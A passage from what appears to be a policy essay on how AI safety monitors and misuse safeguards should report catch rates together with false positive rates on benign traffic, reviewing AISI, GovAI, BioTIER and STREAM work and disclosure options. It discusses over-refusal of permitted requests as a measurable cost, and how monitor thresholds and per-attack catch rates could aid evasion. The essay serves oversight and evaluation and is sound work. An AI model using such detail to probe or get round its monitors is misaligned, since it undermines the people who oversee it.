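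Neither study had a comparison group of journals without the policy, so other changes in the field could explain some of the gains. *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies* gives a reason to suspect this. After STARD appeared, adherence rose from 65% to 74% in studies of heart MRI and from 62% to 79% in CT, but stayed at 72% in SPECT, a third kind of heart scan. Good reporting was more closely associated with a journal's impact factor than with whether its instructions mentioned STARD. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 emergency ultrasound studies reported 66% of the items on average, though only five said they had followed the standard.

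A voluntary checklist for AI monitors would therefore probably change little by itself. Benchmark and conference organizers could instead reject any entry that omits the four counts, and a submission form can check automatically that they are included.

### Guidance on AI safeguards

Guidance on AI safeguards has mostly focused on attacks that get through. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes five steps, in which a developer states what its safeguards must prevent, lists them, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence is enough. The institute also recommends outside review, and regular reassessment would help to catch drifting thresholds. But none of the five steps, as the institute summarises them, covers the burden on legitimate users. The institute's sample requirement is that safeguards must prevent people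 from using the model for cyber attacks, and a system that refuses every request would meet it.

In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues also start with evasion. Their hypothetical developer estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards and works out the remaining risk from that.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is the closest match to the minimum report. It recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks together with false positive rates on benign prompts. It also recommends separate results for each major way a company offers a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. This would prevent a company from quoting the catch rate of its strictest version beside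 the refusal rate of its least strict one.

At least one shared benchmark, presented in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, already includes both questions that models should refuse and questions that they should answer. Models that were safest on the dangerous questions tended to refuse more of the permitted ones. Most of the wrongly refused questions were close to dangerous knowledge, so the permitted set is mainly useful as a source of hard negatives. A company would still need ordinary traffic to estimate how many users it turns away.

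### What companies and small groups can disclose

The minimum report needs only counts from a company's traffic, so a company that fairly objects to releasing private conversations can still publish one. Anthropic, for example, published its rise in refusals on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations without releasing any of them. A company can also say how it sampled its private cases and give its monitor's flag rate at the same threshold on a public collection such as WildChat, which outsiders can compare with other monitors.

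Readers still have to trust the private counts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, offers a way to address this. A developer leaves sensitive details out of the public report, gives them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and publishes a statement from that body. The same arrangement would work for a report on a monitor. The independent body could draw the benign sample itself and confirm the threshold, the counts and the sampling rule.

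Some details in the report could help attackers. A threshold of 0.85 is of little use to someone who can't see the monitor's scores, but it could matter if the monitor is an open model that anyone can run. A company can keep the threshold secret and still publish the catch rate and false positive rate it produces. It can also publish a hash of the threshold, as long as it hashes the number together with a long random string. Otherwise, anyone could try every value from 0.01 to 0.99 and find the match. Catch rates for each kind of attack are more sensitive because they show which attacks work, so they are better left to the outside reviewer. The overall false positive rate is of almost no use to an attacker, so secrecy is a poor reason to leave it out.

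Small groups have the opposite problem. They have nothing to hide but too few benign cases. They can record their own agents doing ordinary work, or use public sets such as the benign tasks in AgentDojo and the 339 sentences in NotInject. If they have only 50 independent cases and see no false alarms, they should report "0 of 50", with an upper limit of about 6% on the false-alarm rate. This result can't show that the monitor meets a 1% budget, but it is enough to rule out a monitor like A, which would be expected to flag 30 of the 50.
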